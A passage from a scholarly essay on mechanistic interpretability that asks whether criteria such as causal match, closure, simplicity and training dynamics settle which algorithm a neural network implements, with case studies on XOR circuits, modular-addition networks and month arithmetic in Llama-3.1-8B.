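where I is the number of bits that one thing tells us about another. So Z predicts its own future as well as the full detail does. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a causal condition, that every difference in X that matters to the future of Z is already visible in Z.

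A level meets a related condition, computational closure, if we can get the simplest machine that predicts it by merging states of the simplest machine that predicts the full detail. When Z depends only on the present state of X, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Their most relevant example is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each unit is either +1 or −1. The connections store several patterns, and the network tends to move towards a stored pattern that resembles its current state. The input to unit j works out as

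hⱼ = the sum over stored patterns μ of (the value of unit j in pattern μ) × (the overlap between μ and the current state).

The individual units enter this formula only through the overlaps. In a network with 1,000 units and five stored patterns, the five overlaps therefore predict their own next values as well as all 1,000 activations do. This is a good reason to say that the network really does compare its state with its memories, and it doesn't depend on that description being short or familiar.

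But a system can have many closed levels. The full description and the trivial level that merges all states into one are always closed. Rosas and colleagues also describe a random walk over a network of nodes grouped into communities, where the current node, its community and the size of that community each form a closed level. In general, the closed levels form a lattice, in which some levels are coarser versions of others and some are not comparable. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, and if the system never leaves its starting state, all 52 groupings are closed because the current group always determines the next one.

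The theory does remove some duplicates. If a system contains two copies of the same process, Rosas and colleagues count both as one computation, which would settle many ties over location. Ties between algorithms are harder. Suppose a network computes XOR with a hidden layer that has different activations for all four inputs, and treat its layers as successive moments. This stretches the theory, which assumes that a system's statistics stay the same over time. Exactly four ways of grouping the hidden states predict the answer as well as the full detail does:

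| What the level keeps | Inputs that it merges |
|---|---|
| Full detail | none |
| OR and AND | 01 with 10 |
| "A and not B", "B and not A" | 00 with 11 |
| The answer alone | 01 with 10, and 00 with 11 |

The middle rows show the two rival algorithms for XOR. Neither is a coarser version of the other, and both predict the answer perfectly, so both satisfy closure.

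## The view that no description is privileged apart from a purpose

All the criteria so far can leave several descriptions tied. Some researchers and philosophers think the question is flawed, because nobody can say which description of a network is best without saying what the description is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that the best explanation depends on who wants it, because people start with different concepts and have different uses in mind. Someone who only wants to make crude changes to a model may need a different amount of detail from someone who wants a guarantee about its performance.

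The view has three versions. The mildest is that once we fix a purpose, there is an objective fact about which description is best. Explanatory pluralists go further and deny that any one way of dividing a network into parts is the true one. The most radical version is that a network computes nothing until someone interprets it.

### Fixing the question

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends the mild position. It asks researchers to specify three things, which together make up a task:

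- μ, a distribution over causal queries, such as "What would the output be if we forced this unit to 1?" The distribution determines how much each query counts.
- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as all sub-networks or all linear mappings.
- D, a measure of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

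The best explanation is the one in E with the lowest error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that error, apart from differences the researchers agreed in advance to ignore. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) fits this scheme because it equals 1 − L when the queries are equally weighted interchange interventions and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. In the hand-made XOR network, reading the first hidden unit as OR has an error of 0, and reading it as AND has an error of 10/16.

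People choose the task, and the network then determines which explanation does best. A researcher can still choose a task that favours a particular explanation, for example by admitting only a short list of candidates. The framework only requires the researcher to report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding.

Researchers can't break a tie by asking fewer questions, though. Suppose at least one admissible explanation answers every query correctly, so the winners are the explanations with no errors. An explanation with no errors on a long list of queries also has none on any part of that list, so adding queries can remove winners but can't create new ones. For the two pathways that copy the same input, adding queries that force single units reduced three tied circuits to one.

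The guarantee doesn't hold if every description makes some errors, as short descriptions of large networks usually do. Suppose description P is wrong on 10% of ordinary runs and description Q on 20%, so P is more accurate. We then add an equal number of interventions, on which P is wrong 30% of the time and Q 20%. Both now average 20%, so adding queries has created a tie.

When a task isn't identifiable, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied descriptions. If a method returns only one, the choice is arbitrary, and a different random seed or setting might have produced another. If we had only ordinary runs of the two-pathway network, for instance, we should report that either pathway is enough to produce the output. This policy is honest but can be hard to use. For the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched, it would mean reporting 159 mappings.

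Even if one description beats all the others, it may be uninformative. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. As a similar check for neural networks, the paper suggests running the same method on copies with random weights.

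In one such test, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of the language model BERT, then did the same with 100 randomly initialised copies. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer. So the best classifier in a well-defined task may mostly reflect information already in the words.

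### When two descriptions count as one

To report a class of tied descriptions, we need to know when two of them are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Two algorithms are equivalent only if they share all of their implementations. The two XOR formulas do not, since the hand-made network implements "(a or b) and not (a and b)" but not "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". If both fitted some larger network perfectly, that shared implementation would make them non-identifiable, but they would still be different algorithms.

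Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate whether two networks are equivalent by comparing their activations. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't contribute to its behaviour on the task. They check whether each network's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. If both networks run the same algorithm, each outcome should occur about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If a network's activations are always closer to its own variant's, the score is 0.

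The method was tested on 600 small transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The networks implemented six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For indirect object identification in larger models, it averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The method can thus detect that networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm.

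But the definition works only if we fix how much detail the descriptions keep. Sun and Toneva prove that without this restriction, any two networks with the same outputs have descriptions that translate perfectly into each other, so "same algorithm" would mean only "same outputs". They also have to restrict the mappings, for the reason Sutter and colleagues gave. So even whether two algorithms are the same depends on choices that a purpose might settle.

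### A winner nobody chose

The best objection to making purposes fundamental is that different purposes may favour the same description. Suppose one person wants to predict the XOR network's answer after a swap, another wants to change the answer, and a third wants to know which kinds of damage would matter. All three do better if they read the first hidden unit as OR rather than AND. They didn't choose this result, and the obvious explanation for it is a fact about the network.

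Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for this kind of stability. They would treat the common assumption that the right parts are single units, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and test which level of description stays the same as conditions change. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. If that pattern is general, we have a reason to prefer the algorithm to a list of components, whatever our purpose.

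However, the complete list of weights is also at least as good as any other description for every purpose, unless we require something shorter. To show that a short description is privileged, we would have to show that it remains the best as we vary the allowed length and the measure of error, as well as the queries.

The mild position doesn't rule out a privileged description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist, who thinks a network implements one particular algorithm, still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Both realists and people who only want a useful model therefore need identifiability.

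### Many decompositions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) challenges an assumption it calls "the One True Decomposition". Interpretability researchers often speak of finding a network's "true" features or carving it at its joints. Williams and colleagues think this assumption affects how researchers interpret results. For example, when larger sparse autoencoders split a feature into finer ones, researchers tend to see a problem because they expect one of the dictionaries to be correct.

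Biologists don't usually expect a system to have a single privileged description. They study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and a mechanism at one level can be part of a mechanism at another. A neuron's firing is a single step in an account of a brain circuit, but it can itself be explained by ion channels opening and closing. Neither account is more real than the other, and which one matters more depends largely on what the researcher wants to know. Williams and colleagues therefore favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models that serve different aims and divide the system differently. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

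Pluralism about levels is convincing for descriptions that differ in level of detail. The account of the ion channels and the account of the brain circuit are both true, and the first helps to explain the second. But the NAND and NOR readings of a single unit aren't related in this way. They disagree about what the unit's intermediate activation means, so pluralism about levels doesn't show that we should accept both.

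Physics seems to offer a closer parallel, since physicists use very different formulations of classical mechanics without worrying about which is right. Consider a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Lagrangian mechanics describes it by its position x and velocity v, and derives its motion from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

L = ½mv² − ½kx².

Hamiltonian mechanics uses the position and the momentum p, and derives the motion from the total energy:

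H = p²/(2m) + ½kx².

The Lagrangian gives one equation for the acceleration, while the Hamiltonian gives two equations, for how fast x and p change. Both predict the same motion, and we can translate between them with p = mv.

Philosophers disagree about whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are two theories or one. North (2019) notes in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics* that people ordinarily treat them as notational variants, but suggests that their mathematical and metaphysical differences may make them distinct. Curiel (2011) argues in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian* that their geometrical structures don't match and that the Lagrangian framework is the natural one for classical systems. Barrett finds in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* that the two meet a formal standard of equivalence on one natural way of characterising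 their structure.

Part of the disagreement is about what equivalence requires. James Weatherall's *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) distinguishes theories that agree about everything we could observe from theories that also have the same interpretation. The physicist Heinrich Hertz compared two "images" of mechanics that seemed to agree on all observations but suggested different conceptions of the physical world. He proposed further considerations for choosing between them.

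Neither side of this debate helps pluralists much. If Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are one theory in two notations, they are unlike incompatible algorithms. We can use the equation p = mv to translate between them in both directions, but we can't translate between the steps of the two XOR formulas, because each formula's steps give the same results for some inputs that the other's steps distinguish.

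If the two formulations are instead separate theories, we have a real choice between them, but philosophers who see it that way offer reasons to think that one is more faithful to the world, not just more useful. Curiel appeals to the generic properties of classical systems, and North had earlier favoured the Hamiltonian version because it needs less mathematical structure.

### Computation relative to an interpreter

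The most radical position is that whether a system is a computer at all depends on someone's purposes and interpretations, not only which computational description of it to use. Searle argued for this in the 1990 address that described the wall running WordStar, and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but has to produce a certain physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle concludes that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. He compares computers to chairs, since a natural object might have the shape of a chair but functions as one only for someone who uses it that way.

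The user of an ordinary computer supplies the interpretation. Users of a language model interpret its words but not its hidden units, so on Searle's view a hidden unit isn't a NAND gate or a NOR gate until a researcher decides to call it one.

Searle still thinks that the facts about a brain limit which patterns researchers can find in it. He accepts that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same structure as a running text editor, and denies only that this would make the brain a computer. Someone who agrees with him can still ask which patterns a network contains and compare them by all the causal tests. Egan goes further in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, arguing that when we say a visual system computes a certain function, we describe the causal organisation that lets it detect edges. The description is simplified, but it is about a real property of the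 system.

Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) gives a newer argument for Searle's conclusion. Voltages vary continuously, while a computation needs a finite set of symbols. A circuit can settle into stable voltages on its own, which Lerchner calls discretisation. Assigning those voltages to symbols is a separate step, "alphabetisation", and requires a "mapmaker", an agent with experiences and concepts for the symbols to stand for. For instance, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation if the mapmaker counts both as 1. Lerchner thinks the argument also applies to neural networks, because computers store their activations as numbers from a finite list.

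Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the mapping, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. It could also be noise if we group the voltages differently. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace Lerchner's claims to Searle and several other writers. They also reject the objection that the argument applies only to an outdated idea of computation.

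The example supports a weaker conclusion than Lerchner draws. The melody and the share prices differ in what the voltages stand for, but the device goes through the same states in the same order either way. Only grouping the voltages differently could give a different algorithm, and the circuit provides evidence about how to group them. If the next component responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts but differently to 0.5, we have a physical reason to group the first two. The example also describes a single series of states, so it leaves out what the device would do in other circumstances, as Putnam's mapping did for the rock.

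### Who interprets the interpreter?

Defenders of the radical position also have to explain how interpretation is possible. If interpreting a system is a kind of computation, then on their view an interpreter's brain performs it only if someone else interprets that brain, and that person needs an interpreter too. The series either never ends or loops back to an earlier interpreter, so no interpretation can come first.

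Searle and Lerchner avoid this regress by denying that interpretation is computation. Searle says a person who consciously follows the rules of long division is carrying out the algorithm, whether or not anyone is watching. Lerchner says the mapmaker is the whole living organism. Its metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states, and no inner agent has to choose them by following an algorithm.

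Both replies are consistent, but they weaken the original argument. If conscious long division is a computation in its own right, computation doesn't always depend on an observer, and Searle needs a separate reason to think that only conscious rule-following can be independent of one. Similarly, if a metabolism can sort its surroundings into discrete states without an interpreter, it is unclear why the later layers of a network can't do the same with the activations they receive.

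Lerchner answers that only an experiencing organism can give such states meaning. That may be true, but it is a claim about minds, and anyone who thinks experience is itself a kind of computation will reject it. Meaning may also be unnecessary here, since we can ask whether a unit works as a NAND gate or a NOR gate without asking what its states mean to anyone. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, examined Searle's arguments, including those that appeal to an inner interpreter and to consciousness, and concluded that their key premises need further support.

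## What the criteria say about networks that do modular arithmetic

Small networks that do modular arithmetic are good for testing whether the criteria agree when applied to the same network, because several research groups have examined these networks closely and described them in conflicting ways. In arithmetic modulo 12, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Each network receives two numbers, scores every possible answer and picks the one with the highest score.

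### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all the pairs of numbers. They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles with two formulas from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

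On a clock face each hour covers 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which belong to an angle of 60°, or 2 o'clock. Each candidate answer gets a score equal to the cosine of its angular distance from 60°. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for its neighbours and −1 for 8 o'clock.

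If the network used only one circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to tell apart reliably. The network instead adds up the scores from five circles. Each circle arranges the numbers in a different order, so a wrong answer that scores well on one scores badly on others.

Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The error grew much larger when they deleted any of the five frequencies, one for each circle, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five.

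The network soon got every training pair right, but did badly on all other pairs until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The network had memorised the answers early in training, so a table of those answers is a rival to the trigonometric description.

For the finished network, the criteria all favour the trigonometric algorithm. Deleting the five frequencies it uses ruins the network's performance, and the network succeeds on pairs that were not in its training data. A table of all 12,769 answers would be a longer description, taking about 87,000 bits plus a mapping from each answer to its place in the network. Training also favoured the algorithm, because weight decay removed the memorised answers once a method with smaller weights could replace them.

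Partway through training, the criteria support different descriptions of the network. Between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, so a test of the network's answers would have suggested that it was still relying on memory. But deleting the five frequencies increasingly harmed its performance on the training pairs, so the network was already partly using the trigonometric method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two kinds of circuit, memorising and generalising, matter for the error in this task. If so, the partly trained network was a mixture of the two, and neither description was right on its own.

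### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this trigonometric method the clock algorithm and described an alternative, the pizza algorithm, which also uses circles. They found the pizza algorithm in a transformer with constant attention. In such a network, the layer that combines the two numbers gives them fixed weights, so it can add their positions but can't multiply them.

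The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies at 30°. These two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, on a line that also contains the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite pizza slices. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since 420° and 60° are both 2 o'clock.

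A network can double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. It can compute each absolute value with a pair of units, as Lehman and Stanley's hand-built network does.

The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although their sums are different. More generally, the scores for answer c on a circle with frequency w are

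clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock gives the right answer to 11 + 3 a score of 1, while the pizza gives it 0.5, because 11 and 3 are far apart on the circle. The networks that Zhong and colleagues studied add modulo 59, so no two numbers are exactly opposite. With several circles, one can give the right answer a high score where another gives it a low one.

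Both kinds of network were perfectly accurate, so Zhong and colleagues had to look at their scores and internal states:

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly the scores respond to small changes in either number | 99% | 33% |
| How little the right answer's score depends on a − b, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

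The pizza algorithm starts by averaging, so it treats the two numbers alike. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. Keeping only one circle in the constant-attention network reduced its accuracy to zero for certain differences between the numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

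Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention strengths between these two extremes and found a sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention became stronger. But only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, so other algorithms are also common.

Later work disputes how different the two kinds of network are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of trained networks, as well as two of the models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the units by frequency and found that the inputs to each group formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm relies on, in both the supposed clock network and the pizza network. They concluded that the clock circuit does not occur naturally and that both architectures implement the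 same algorithm.

I think that conclusion is too strong. The evidence shows that the two kinds of network begin the calculation in much the same way, but some units in the ordinary-attention networks also respond directly to the sum. The test of how the scores respond to either number still gave very different average results for the two kinds, although it couldn't classify every network. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding their positions first, form a different shape that keeps the two positions separate.

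### A description that covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us replace one large calculation with several small ones. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that fits both results.

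In a network that adds modulo 66, a unit with frequency 11 repeats its response every six numbers, so it treats 0, 6, 12 and so on alike. Such a set is called a coset. Since 67 is prime, a network that adds modulo 67 has no useful exact cosets. Each unit instead responds to numbers that lie close together on its own circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and several frequencies together leave one clear answer.

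They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six random frequencies give at least a 95% chance that the correct answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. The description fitted transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Networks that added modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

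This makes the clock and the pizza compatible only by leaving out how they differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their method to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links. Programmers can implement breadth-first search with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but predicting how the scores depend on a − b still requires choosing between the clock and the pizza.

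The description also assumes that most units settle on a single frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this pattern in two-layer networks trained on all pairs, with the frequencies spread almost evenly over the units. But Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that training a network with one hidden unit need not lead to a single frequency.

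### Shuffling five objects

Researchers have trained networks to take two rearrangements of five objects and compute the effect of doing one after the other. There are 120 such rearrangements, and with the rule for combining them they form a mathematical group, as the numbers 0 to 11 do under addition modulo 12.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the trigonometric description to groups in general. They argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and finds the rearrangement whose matrix matches the product. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and argued that it uses cosets. On their account, a unit helps check whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain set, such as the rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

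Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that individual units have both of the properties on which these accounts rely, but neither account fully explains how the units work together. Wu and colleagues explain this using what they call ρ-sets. The main example is a set of five evenly spaced directions in four-dimensional space, one for each of the five objects. Rearranging the objects rearranges the directions to match. The network has at least one unit for each pair of directions, and the sum of the units' contributions is highest for the right answer.

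Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A compact proof guarantees that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right, without anyone having to run the network on every input. A description of the network is good if it leads to a short proof and the guaranteed share is close to the network's true accuracy.

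The procedure has four steps:

1. Use the description to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, calculate by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised version.
3. Calculate the most by which the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which some of the lead must remain.

If the right answer leads by 10 points and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must also get that input right. A wrong description weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because step 3 measures how far the real network departs from the description. The proof is short only if the description saves work. In the ideal ρ-set network, symmetry makes every pair of rearrangements behave alike, so checking one pair is enough for step 2.

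Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Running each one on every input took 2.20 seconds and proved its exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. The ρ-set proofs took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. On inspection, 45 networks departed from the ρ-set description in recognisable ways. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The coset description gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

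The causal evidence was less decisive. Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction from a network that the account could not apply to. The interventions' success therefore did little to confirm the account, although their failure could have counted strongly against it.

Compact proofs have the opposite weakness. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for a description, but a poor one may only mean that nobody has found a good way to turn the description into a proof. Wu and colleagues admit that the assumptions in their coset proof may have been too pessimistic. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* found that small errors without any pattern add up and weaken the guarantee, which is a serious obstacle to using the method on large models.

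### Months in a language model

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours. Although language models place months around a circle, as they do weekdays, Llama-3.1-8B does not find the answer by moving halfway around a circle of twelve.

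They first used interchange interventions with a linear mapping to find where the calculation happens. Just before the main processing step of layer 18, they could replace the starting month with over 95% accuracy. After that step, that accuracy fell by about 80 points, and they could replace the answer instead. But they found no circle of months for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the two numbers.

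The best evidence against the circle of twelve comes from copying states between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high), and never a month. It also gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15. Both correspond to March and are the same point on a circle of twelve, so a model that had added on that circle could not have given different numbers for them.

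The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. It answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the offset was twelve or less, and most of its errors were on questions that required counting past the end of the year. For wrong answers to questions such as "twenty months after October", moving the state into an ordinary addition problem still revealed the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. So the model often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

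Circles do play a part in the addition itself. The model represents totals on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. This fits the answers that were 100 too high, because 14 and 114 are at the same point on all the circles that Feucht and colleagues identified. They trained linear detectors for these circles on ordinary sums alone and used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although this required signals much stronger than the model's normal ones.

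Only 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the addition in that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, and their results may not hold for other models.

### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies the five criteria to these cases. P marks a verdict from the papers, and A marks an application not found in them. The clock and pizza column is about the constant-attention network.

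| Criterion | Memorised table or trigonometric algorithm | Clock or pizza | Matrices, cosets or ρ-sets | Circle of twelve or base-10 sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal match | Trigonometric (P) | Pizza (P) | No verdict (P) | Base-10 (P) |
| Simplicity | Trigonometric (A) | Depends on the language (A) | ρ-sets, for about half the networks (P) | Circle for months alone, base-10 for all tasks (A) |
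| New inputs | Trigonometric (P) | No verdict (A) | No verdict (A) | Base-10 (P) |
| Training | Trigonometric (P) | No verdict (A) | ρ-sets (A) | No verdict (A) |
| Shared variables | Trigonometric (A) | No verdict (A) | Matrices and cosets (A) | Both qualify (A) |

All five criteria agree only about the memorised table, a rival description that gives no answers for new pairs unless someone adds them. The clock and the pizza give the same answers to all 3,481 sums modulo 59, so testing new inputs can't distinguish them unless we also compare the scores. They also use the same circles, so shared variables can't distinguish them either. The clock is simpler if multiplication counts as a basic operation, but the pizza may be simpler if we allow only the operations of ordinary units. We therefore have to choose between them by causal match, including the evidence from the scores.

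The criteria conflict for the networks that combine rearrangements. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined have the properties described by the matrix and coset accounts, but only about half fit the full ρ-set description. If we prefer whatever different networks have in common, we should choose the matrix and coset accounts, even though they are less complete. Evidence from training favors the ρ-set description. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The ρ-set description explains this difference, because a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the common kind and at least 100 for the rare one.

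In Llama, simplicity depends on how much we want to describe. For one task, a single step around a circle of twelve is simpler than adding and then converting the sum, but across several tasks, one method of addition is simpler than a separate circle for each. Shared variables don't decide between the descriptions either, because both use variables found in other systems. The cycle of months exists in the world, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity in networks trained on modular addition, while earlier studies had found decimal circles in language models. Only the interventions show which of these variables the model uses to add.

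The training criterion can also conflict with evidence from inside a network. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changed how training divides its updates among the units of a network that adds modulo 31. With ordinary training, the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first layer carried the computation, compared with 254 when every unit received an equally large update. The networks passed the same tests for the trigonometric algorithm, but those that concentrated the computation in fewer units learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting units they had barely used. The networks more plausibly run the same algorithm and differ in how many spare units they have, but Morrison's proposal that learning speed determines the algorithm implies that they run different ones.

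## Whether a criterion settles what is computed or only what is convenient to say

Suppose researchers broke every tie by choosing the description published first. They would choose the clock algorithm over the pizza algorithm, because Nanda and colleagues published before Zhong and colleagues. Everyone who applied this rule would get the same result, and it would rarely leave a tie, but nobody would think it revealed how a network adds.

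So a rule can choose between descriptions without determining which algorithm a network in fact implements. To determine that, it would have to meet four conditions:

1. Independence: the result doesn't depend on who describes the network, or why.
2. Decisiveness: the rule picks one description, or several that don't differ in anything that matters.
3. Relevance: the rule rests on something that makes a difference to what the network does.
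4. A possible basis for experience: if we use the rule to decide whether a network has experiences, it rests only on features that experience could depend on.

The publication rule fails on relevance, since the network would add in the same way whatever the dates.

### Who would reject the conditions

A fact about the network is roughly something that is true however we choose to describe it. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) propose testing for this by renaming a system's variables without changing how they affect one another. A property of the system itself stays the same after the renaming, just as a triangle's angles stay the same when we swap the x and y axes. Which side of a coin counts as heads can change with the renaming, because it is only a convention.

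Ma and Kanai separate the choice of labels from two other choices. The first is where the system ends, what its variables are and which interventions to allow, and the second is how finely to describe the system. They concede that researchers need a theory to make the first choice. But an experiment can show that choice to be wrong by failing to produce the effects it implies, which can't happen with a label. Once researchers have made the first choice, Ma and Kanai think the system's own behaviour can determine the right level of detail.

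Searle and Lerchner would reject independence as a condition because they think no computational description can meet it. Bishop and Nasuto agree that tying a description to real mechanisms limits the options but still requires an observer. Ma and Kanai seem right that grouping voltages differs from naming them. However, ruling out some groupings doesn't show that only one is right.

Chalmers would reject decisiveness as a condition, because he accepts that a brain implements many automata at once. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) similarly acknowledge that groupings of states at several grains can meet their requirements for being the system's own. These requirements include that physical processes carry the transitions between groups, and that the current group, together with any input or intervention, determines the next one. We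 can consistently say that a network implements every algorithm that meets the requirements, but then we can't appeal to "the" algorithm it implements when the answer to a further question depends on which one we choose.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) defend a strong form of relevance in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They hold that to exist physically is to be able to affect things and be affected by them, an idea they trace to Plato's *Sophist*. Here it is enough to make the weaker claim that a fact can't be part of how a network does something if it makes no difference to what the network does. Philosophers who define a structure's function by its history would disagree, as would those who, like Shagrir, think the content of a state helps determine the computation. Their view is more plausible as an account of what a structure is for than of how it works.

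Almost everyone would accept the condition about experience as stated, but they disagree about which features qualify. The central difficulty, according to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), is that what a system computes depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, while experience presumably depends only on what actually happens. The paper cites Klein's example of anaesthesia, which presumably works by blocking processes that would otherwise have occurred, not ones that would have stayed idle.

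On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a programmer's version of the problem. He imagines running a supposedly conscious Python program on one input, then replacing its variables with the values they take on that input and deleting every branch that didn't run. The shorter program goes through roughly the same steps, yet it would be less conscious if the unused branches mattered to consciousness. Maudlin's Olympia thought experiment raises the same problem with machinery instead of code.

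Kanai and Ma reply that unrealised possibilities count only when they belong to parts that are active in the actual run. A register that the machine reads and writes at every step qualifies, but a disconnected backup doesn't. It is less clear whether a unit with zero activation counts as active. If it doesn't, the organisation that matters for experience could change from one input to the next.

### The criteria against the conditions

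Causal match does well on independence and relevance once we fix the class of allowed mappings. It fails on decisiveness because any algorithm for the task can fit if we allow every mapping, and several can still fit if we allow only simple ones. Closure, the requirement that states at a level of description be enough to predict later states at that level, also fails on decisiveness. It doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but both sets of intermediate steps for XOR satisfy it.

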